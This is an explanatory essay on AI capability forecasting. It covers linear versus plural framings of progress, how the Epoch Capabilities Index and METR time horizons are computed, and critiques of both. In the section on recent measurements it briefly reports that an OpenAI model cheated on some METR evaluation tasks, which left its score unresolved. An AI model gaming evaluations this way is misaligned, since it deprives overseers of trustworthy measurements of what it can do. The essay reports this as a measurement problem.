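# Linear and Plural Trajectories in AI Capability Forecasts, and How the Framing Shapes Their Reception

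## What an AI capability forecast contains and four ways it can be linear

An AI capability forecast estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some future date, or when they will be able to do a particular thing. Survey researchers, forecasting websites, think tanks, government foresight offices and AI companies all make such forecasts. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and the dates have changed a lot in a few years. The AGI estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND.

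Forecasters often draw their result as one curve of rising capability that crosses a threshold on a particular date. Linear framing presents AI progress this way, as movement along a single line, whether growth is steady, exponential or slowing. Plural framing presents two or more trajectories, where a trajectory is the course AI development takes over time, including both what people build and how fast it improves. Critics and defenders of linear framing often talk past each other, partly because "linear" has at least four meanings in this debate and partly because a forecast has several parts, any of which a forecaster can reduce to a single line.

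### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has four parts: a measurable quantity, a milestone, a probability distribution over dates, and a summary for the public. Many published forecasts leave one out.

The quantity forecast is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The evaluation group METR uses a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and guessed that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months.

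A milestone is a defined level of capability whose arrival date the forecaster tries to estimate. Kokotajlo's is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He supposed that this corresponds to an uplift of about 20x. To reach it, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4x, and starting from there shortens the wait to about 13 months. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low, and starting from 1.2x lengthens the wait to about 33 months. This small model shows how a measurement, an assumed growth rate and a threshold combine to produce a date, though the group's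 published dates come from a larger model.

People can agree about the quantity and still disagree about when the milestone will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's middle estimate for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of the gap comes from how closely each thinks benchmark scores track progress towards human-level AI, so they could expect the same scores next year and still have AGI forecasts that are decades apart.

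The wording of the milestone matters at least as much. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

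An honest answer to "when?" is then a probability distribution, with some probability for each year and some for "never". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines two numbers commonly used to summarize it. The modal year is the most likely year of arrival, and the median date is the date by which arrival has a 50% chance. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The modal year is 2027, even though arrival that year has only a 16% chance, and the median date is the end of 2030. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to be lopsided like this because a future milestone can't arrive before today but could be decades away. Running a model once with every input set to its median can also give a date far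 from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast whether and when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

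The institute's own heading shortened this to a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", leaving out the condition. Once the 80% chance that the condition holds is included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and it does not reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. The 40% is approximate because multiplying two panel medians is not quite the same as multiplying each expert's own numbers and then taking the median. The forecast also contains no measured quantity or curve, since each panellist weighed whatever evidence seemed relevant.

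### Predictions, scenarios and recommendations

Futures researchers sort their work by the question it answers. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) distinguishes what will happen, what can happen, and how someone could reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking, which lead to predictions, scenarios and recommendations respectively.

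A scenario is a concrete, internally consistent story of one possible future, with or without a probability. Climate scientists use the word more strictly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) reserves "forecast" for the outcomes considered most likely and describes scenarios as alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods". GO-Science, the British government's science office, follows that usage in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It offers five futures for testing policies against and declines to estimate how likely any of them is. AI forecasters have used the word more loosely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) tells one detailed story, calls it one of many possible futures, and still gives predictive accuracy as its goal.

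In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published another long scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. The group labels it a recommendation and writes that, within the story, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. A reader who took the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* as two estimates of the same event would wrongly conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

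Predictions can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast milestone dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government deliberately slowed AI development, the milestones would arrive later, but this would not prove those forecasts wrong.

### Four senses of "linear"

GO-Science writes that uneven progress complicates "simple linear narratives" because AI systems excel in some domains and fail in others. This challenges the assumption of a single scale, on which one number can rank AI systems by capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is a careful attempt to build such a scale. It combines many benchmarks statistically so that models that were never tested on the same benchmarks receive comparable scores.

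Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, uses "linear" in a different sense. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) warns of plateaus and reversals followed by sudden jumps. He questions the assumption that one mathematical trend describes how capability changes over time, which could be false even if the scale used to measure capability is sound.

A forecast can also be linear in assuming a single route, where there is one way forward and only speed is open to choice. In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, the science policy scholar Andy Stirling observes that politicians speak of "the way forward" without saying which way, which narrows debate to how much, how fast and who leads. Whether AI development offers several routes is a factual question that his argument, which is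 about technology in general, cannot settle by itself.

Finally, a single headline is one year or one story presented in place of a range of possibilities. It is a feature of the presentation, so any forecast can have one, however broad the underlying analysis.

A forecast can make one of these assumptions without making the others. An exponential curve bends upwards on ordinary graph paper and runs straight on a logarithmic axis, but it is a single line on both, so replacing steady growth with exponential growth leaves the framing as linear as before. A forecast can also contain several curves that all follow one route. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four main scenarios that range from stalled to accelerating progress. A reader who saw only those four would learn about speed but very little about direction.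 The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel produced a single headline with no underlying curve. A forecaster could also reject the single scale by scoring nine abilities separately, yet still assume that people will build only bigger versions of today's systems.

So evidence against one kind of linearity does not automatically count against another. Proof that AI abilities are uneven would count against measuring them on a single scale, but it would leave open whether each ability follows a smooth trend and have no bearing on whether newspapers should print a forecast year.

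### Understanding, belief and action

A forecast's effect on its audience also has separable parts. One is whether readers understand what the forecaster meant. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with the output of a new model set to median inputs, as if the two were the same statistic. That is a failure of understanding, regardless of how readers reacted to the comparison.

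Believing a forecast is different from understanding it, since a reader can understand a distribution and still reject it, or misread it and be persuaded. The natural test of belief is whether the reader's own estimate changes, which a comprehension quiz does not measure.

Officials who believe a forecast may not act on it. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, in part because an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Two officials who accept the same forecast may also act differently because they have different goals or tolerate different risks. Officials can also use a forecast without believing it. GO-Science reports that British departments used its earlier set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, which an official can do without thinking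 any of the scenarios likely.

Anyone who finds that a plural presentation "works better" therefore has to say which of these improved. A chart with five lines might reduce misreadings but also reduce action, if officials conclude that nobody knows what will happen.

### The complaint and the defence

Critics say linear framing attracts attention but leaves out things the audience needs to know. Leicht grants that linear extrapolations are effective political communication in the short term. But if progress then pauses, policymakers may decide that the warnings were false and discount the next ones, just as cheaper computing power and wider adoption set up a faster jump. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre on technology and sustainability, objects to technology policy that treats development as a one-track "race to the future", because attention then settles on whichever path incumbent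 interests promote most strongly. Sarma and colleagues would ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Even the AI Futures Project, which itself forecasts along a single line using a measure of computing power adjusted for better software, concedes that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

The defence of a single line is that it is clear, testable and easy to update. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to work with even when that story is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. The AI Futures Project routinely writes down a trajectory, later checks whether events are roughly on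 track, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the story to match. In August 2026 it estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that a steady 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Updates can go in either direction and take one sentence to report, as when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A common scale makes this kind of checking possible across many tests at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts recent progress at the frontier at 0.55 units a year, about the distance between OpenAI's models GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A simple extrapolation gives a further 1.65 units between October 2025 and October 2028, which anyone with the scores can check at the end of that period.

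## Whether AI capability fits on one scale

The units in that extrapolation come from a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI capability fits on a single scale, this index should show it, because it draws on dozens of benchmarks and its makers have been open about their assumptions.

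### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of capability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 therefore requires linking the easy tests to the hard ones.

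The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links them with a formula that resembles those used in educational testing. Every model gets one number, its capability C. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point, so a benchmark with a steep slope goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a small range of capability.

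Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have slope 2. Model P takes only the easy test and scores 88%. The logistic function gives 88% when its input is 2, so 2 × (C − 1) = 2 and P's capability is 2. Model Q takes only the hard test and scores 27%, which corresponds to an input of −1, so 2 × (C − 3) = −1 and Q's capability is 2.5. The two models never took the same test, but the formula puts them on one scale, where Q ranks higher despite its much lower score. It also predicts that P would score about 12% on the hard test and Q about 95% on the easy one.

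Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer starts with rough guesses for every C, D and α, calculates the scores they imply, and adjusts all the guesses together to minimize the squared gaps between implied and actual scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks link the two. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and excluded any model with three scores or fewer.

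The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one at 100, just as 30°C is not 50% hotter than 20°C.

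The formula represents each model's capability as a single number. Its inventors concede that no single number really captures what a model can do, but they defend the assumption as the simplest one to try first. Several researchers have tried to measure how much a single number leaves out by looking at how scores on different benchmarks vary together.

### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

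Their usual tool is principal component analysis. It starts with a table that has a row for every model and a column for every benchmark, and treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first component is the direction in which these points are most spread out. It is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as any one sum can. The next component accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If the cloud of points is long and thin, one number per model loses little information. If it is equally wide in every direction and there are twelve benchmarks, each component accounts for about a twelfth of the variation, so any single number loses most of the information.

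Recent studies have mostly found that a single dimension accounts for a large share of the variation in AI benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used data from a public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, collected on 6 July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used factor analysis, a related method that looks for hidden variables behind the correlations. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Those scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not fully independent. For human cognitive tests, the usual figure is 40–60%.

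The share of variation that the first component captures depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of video understanding, computer use and game playing, and found that the first component captured only about half the variation. Zhu's main analysis had excluded the one benchmark on its list that used images. A more varied set of tests is a likely reason for Epoch AI's lower figure, though the methods also differ in other ways, such as Epoch AI having to estimate many missing scores.

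Epoch AI also examined the second component, which gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's Claude models, while GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o score lowest. The component was only borderline significant against random data, but a similar pattern appears in the errors of the original index. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark on which Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

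Zhu asked the narrower question of whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something that academic tests miss. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. In a structural test, those four did not form a factor of their own, and under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the data supported only one factor. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variation on the hidden economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 80.8%. The reduction in error was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero, and the three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better.

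The two tests give different results because one is stricter. The second dimension had to stand out from what random data would produce with only 96 rows to count as a factor, and it fell well short. It only had to reduce the error a little to help prediction. It reduced the error with linear models but increased it with tree-based ones, which fitted the economic benchmarks less well. Summarizing this leaderboard with a single number therefore loses some information, but not much.

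Data on individual questions show the separate parts more clearly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the answers better than a general factor alone. On held-back data, the combined version scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is guesswork, against 0.90 for the general factor alone. Six unrelated factors predicted about as well as the combined version but described the correlations much worse. The researchers also found that when larger models improve on one benchmark, they can get worse on another, which a single rising number would hide.

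### Why scores rise together

It is tempting to conclude from these correlations that capability is one thing. An invented example shows why that does not follow.

| Model | Year | Coding score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 30% |
| B | 2023 | 30% | 20% |
| C | 2026 | 80% | 90% |
| D | 2026 | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, the correlation between coding and vision is 0.95, and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variation. Within each year, however, the model that is better at coding is worse at vision, so the correlation is −1. The high overall correlation comes from three years of progress on both skills, and it would be just as high if separate teams had improved coding and vision without sharing ideas.

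Real samples have the same problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories). It warned that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Size has a similar effect, because larger models tend to score higher on all tests. Zhu cites an earlier analysis by Ryan Kearns of an open leaderboard, in which removing the effect of scale cut the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

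Researchers can correct for date by subtracting from each score what the release date alone would predict. When Zhu did so, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the sample was too small to show how much date matters. Counting each base model only once gave a drop of 24.1 points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a similar correction for 19 models on five benchmarks, which lowered the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Real models therefore differ from the four in the table, because something common to all the tests remains after the correction.

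Whether to subtract the shared trend depends on what the number is for. Someone choosing between two models released this month should want the trend removed, since both models have benefited from it. A forecaster estimating how far the whole field will move in three years needs it left in, because subtracting it would remove real progress.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened, which is plausible but not established. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation on five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77%. For the period after September 2024, he reports 64%, but from only four models and four benchmarks. He attributes the decline to companies first following the same approach of larger models and more data, then diverging as some concentrated on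 step-by-step reasoning or on code. These samples are tiny, and his significance test did not confirm a second factor in any period he could test. He rules out release date as the cause of the fall from 92% to 77% because models within a six-month period are nearly the same age, but the earlier period lasted thirteen months, so differences in release date may have raised the 92% figure more.

Even a strong common factor among models of the same age could have either of two causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. If the cause is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. If the cause is contingent, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that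 do everything.

If the cause is deep, an ability that nobody measures or invests in should still rise with the index, but if the cause is contingent, that ability could stay where it is. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for a contingent cause, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent cause, though the gains from such data might still spread to other tasks.

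Epoch AI suggests testing whether benchmark scores share a deep cause by using an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined result correlated strongly (0.86) with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect if there were a deep cause. But the picture version of one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). Ten models are too few to settle the question, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were trained on.

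### Correct order without meaningful intervals

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even if models line up along one dimension, the distances between them may have no meaning. A thermometer has equal intervals, so the step from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as the step from 2°C to 3°C. Exam scores lack this property. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. Claims that AI progress is accelerating or hitting a wall compare distances, so they need a scale with equal intervals.

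Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 73% the next and 88% the year after. In percentage points, progress is slowing, from a gain of 23 to a gain of 15. The odds of a right answer against a wrong one are about 1, 2.7 and 7.3, so on that scale progress is accelerating. The natural logarithms of those odds, the scale used in logistic models, are about 0, 1 and 2, so progress is steady. All three scales put the models in the same order, and the scores alone cannot establish which scale is linear in capability.

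The index's intervals depend on its use of the logistic curve. Epoch AI says that the scale is linear and that a 10-point jump should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay argues that this is true only by assumption, because other S-shaped curves can fit the benchmark data equally well and would space the models differently. The choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. The models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their index scores, so charts of the two look much the same. Claims about acceleration depend more on the choice of scale. Progress that is roughly linear on the index is exponential on METR's time horizon, and the two charts give very different impressions of the same models.

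*Rosetta Stone* estimates that progress at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Reasoning models arrived later that year, so the speed-up may be real. But many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks at which reasoning models do best, arrived at about the same time. Adding many such tests tilts the index towards reasoning, which makes reasoning models appear to leap ahead. The new benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The fitting assumes that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, and if that is wrong, it cannot reliably separate faster-improving models from more sensitive tests. The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive. The paper's own method for detecting acceleration cannot settle the question, since it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories that contained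 no acceleration.

Using a well-defined unit does not make the relation between a measure and what a model can do any clearer. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower values are better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki stressed that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which values. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the measure covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came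 from later stages.

Defenders of a single capability score can point out that it predicts held-out results. *Rosetta Stone* related capability scores to time horizons for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then predicted the other 40%. The score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Zhu's test also supports using a single number. Release date and scale explained about 46% of the variation on a hidden economic benchmark, while the average of the other scores explained 77%, so the average reflects much more than how new or large a model is. The average may predict performance less well on a wholly new kind of task, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors.

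This is a good reason to use the index, but it does not answer the objection about intervals. Anyone could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, adjust the curves to match, and predict the same scores for existing models. The choice of axis starts to matter when a forecaster extends a straight line into the future. In the example above, repeating the last year's gain gives 95% on the logistic axis, about 92% on the odds axis, and an impossible 103% in percentage points. The next model's score will show which forecast was closest. A forecaster can therefore reasonably prefer one axis because straight lines on it have predicted well, without claiming that equal distances mean equal gains in intelligence.

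### Uneven results in OpenAI's own research

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", are harder to fit on a single scale because they come from real work. OpenAI estimated that its coding agents, doing research tasks without help, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates in between for communication (69%), analysis (58%) and building research infrastructure (43%). Meanwhile, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

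OpenAI also tracks a single number, its internal version of the Epoch index. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. The two rates cover different periods, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a speed-up. According to the report, OpenAI also warned that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the success rates partly reflect those choices.

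Success rates of 79% and 25% are compatible with a single scale, because some tasks are harder than others. If the agents have a capability of 0, monitoring has a difficulty of −1.3, serving code has a difficulty of 1.1, and both tasks have a slope of 1, the index formula gives expected scores of 79% and 25%. Stronger evidence against a single scale would be two models whose ranking changes with the task, as it does for Claude and Gemini models on coding and images. Success rates for one company's agents cannot show such a change.

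But a forecaster who knows only the index value cannot work out either percentage. The forecaster also needs to know how difficult each kind of work is for AI, and difficulty for people is a poor guide. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with eleven people on a task that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens. People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. Many of the models had access to the full record but failed to use it, especially when the boxes appeared as images. Across the tests, the order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the order for people. For the other eight models, it was unrelated to the human order or partly reversed.

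The y-axis essay suggests that language models may share one common axis and humans another, with the two only loosely correlated. If so, an index could rank AI systems well but be a poor guide to when they reach human level, the milestone in many forecasts. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Benchmarks also tend to be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from the index greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can complete in practice.

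Unevenness matters most when a milestone requires many abilities at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the slowest occupation sets the date. The same applies to a single project that needs an agent to monitor a training run, build infrastructure and write serving code, with the success rates above. The average is 49%, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three succeed without human help is about 8%. Raising the monitoring rate from 79% to 100% would lift that chance to about 11%, while raising the serving rate from 25% to 50% would double it to about 17%.

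## Whether one curve can carry a forecast

Forecasting from a capability scale requires an assumption about how scores will change with time. Forecasters usually fit a curve to past results and extend it. They most often use METR's time horizon, perhaps because hours of human work mean more to most people than points on an index. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's graph for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

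### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

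METR's March 2026 review of its own method gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, p is the model's chance of success, and σ is the same logistic function that the Epoch index uses. A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, with less weight on tasks that closely resemble each other. When t equals h, p is σ(0), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

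The same formula gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β × ln(h/t) must equal ln 4, and

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 5 hours, the 80% horizon is 1.25 hours when β is 1 and about half an hour when β is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how long a task they can do fairly reliably. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

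Among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest measurements

The first four figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The fifth comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the last from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

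| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured May 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a working week |

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out,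 and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR then added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. The long-run trend in METR's original paper was a doubling every six to seven months, or three- to fourfold growth each year. Because the tasks changed, the last row of the table is only roughly comparable with the others.

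### Common misreadings

The hours on METR's graph measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, though many people read them as how long an AI can work unaided. Faster, Please!, for example, introduced METR to its readers as a group that tests how long AI systems "can autonomously handle difficult real-world tasks". AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may never work for 16 hours at a stretch. A batch of small tasks also does not count as one long task, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

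METR's time horizons also depend on the type of task. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of its main developers at METR wrote that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour software horizon would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of using a computer by sight. The note puts the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

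METR gives several reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't replace someone who works an eight-hour day, though some readers assume it can. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would be much faster. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably need it for more complicated failures.

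These mistakes began with the first results. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people were wrong to take the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, because it provided little evidence about AGI and counted against the most aggressive forecasts. By 2026, METR's own staff were asking for restraint. Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

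After the Mythos result set off alarm on social media, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a related complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that a claim about software tasks is not a claim about general intelligence. He wanted figures for 95% or 99% success. METR agrees that such figures would be useful but cannot produce them yet. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each length band, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model would have a horizon of zero.

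### Criticism of the method

Witkin makes the most thorough attack in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks are automatically scored, involve no other agents, and rarely require careful use of limited resources or penalize a mistake. The human times come from a small and, he thinks, biased sample of METR's peers. METR's original paper rated tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share the awkward features of real work. Witkin points out that no model scored above 30% on the messier half, which he thinks should have been the main result.

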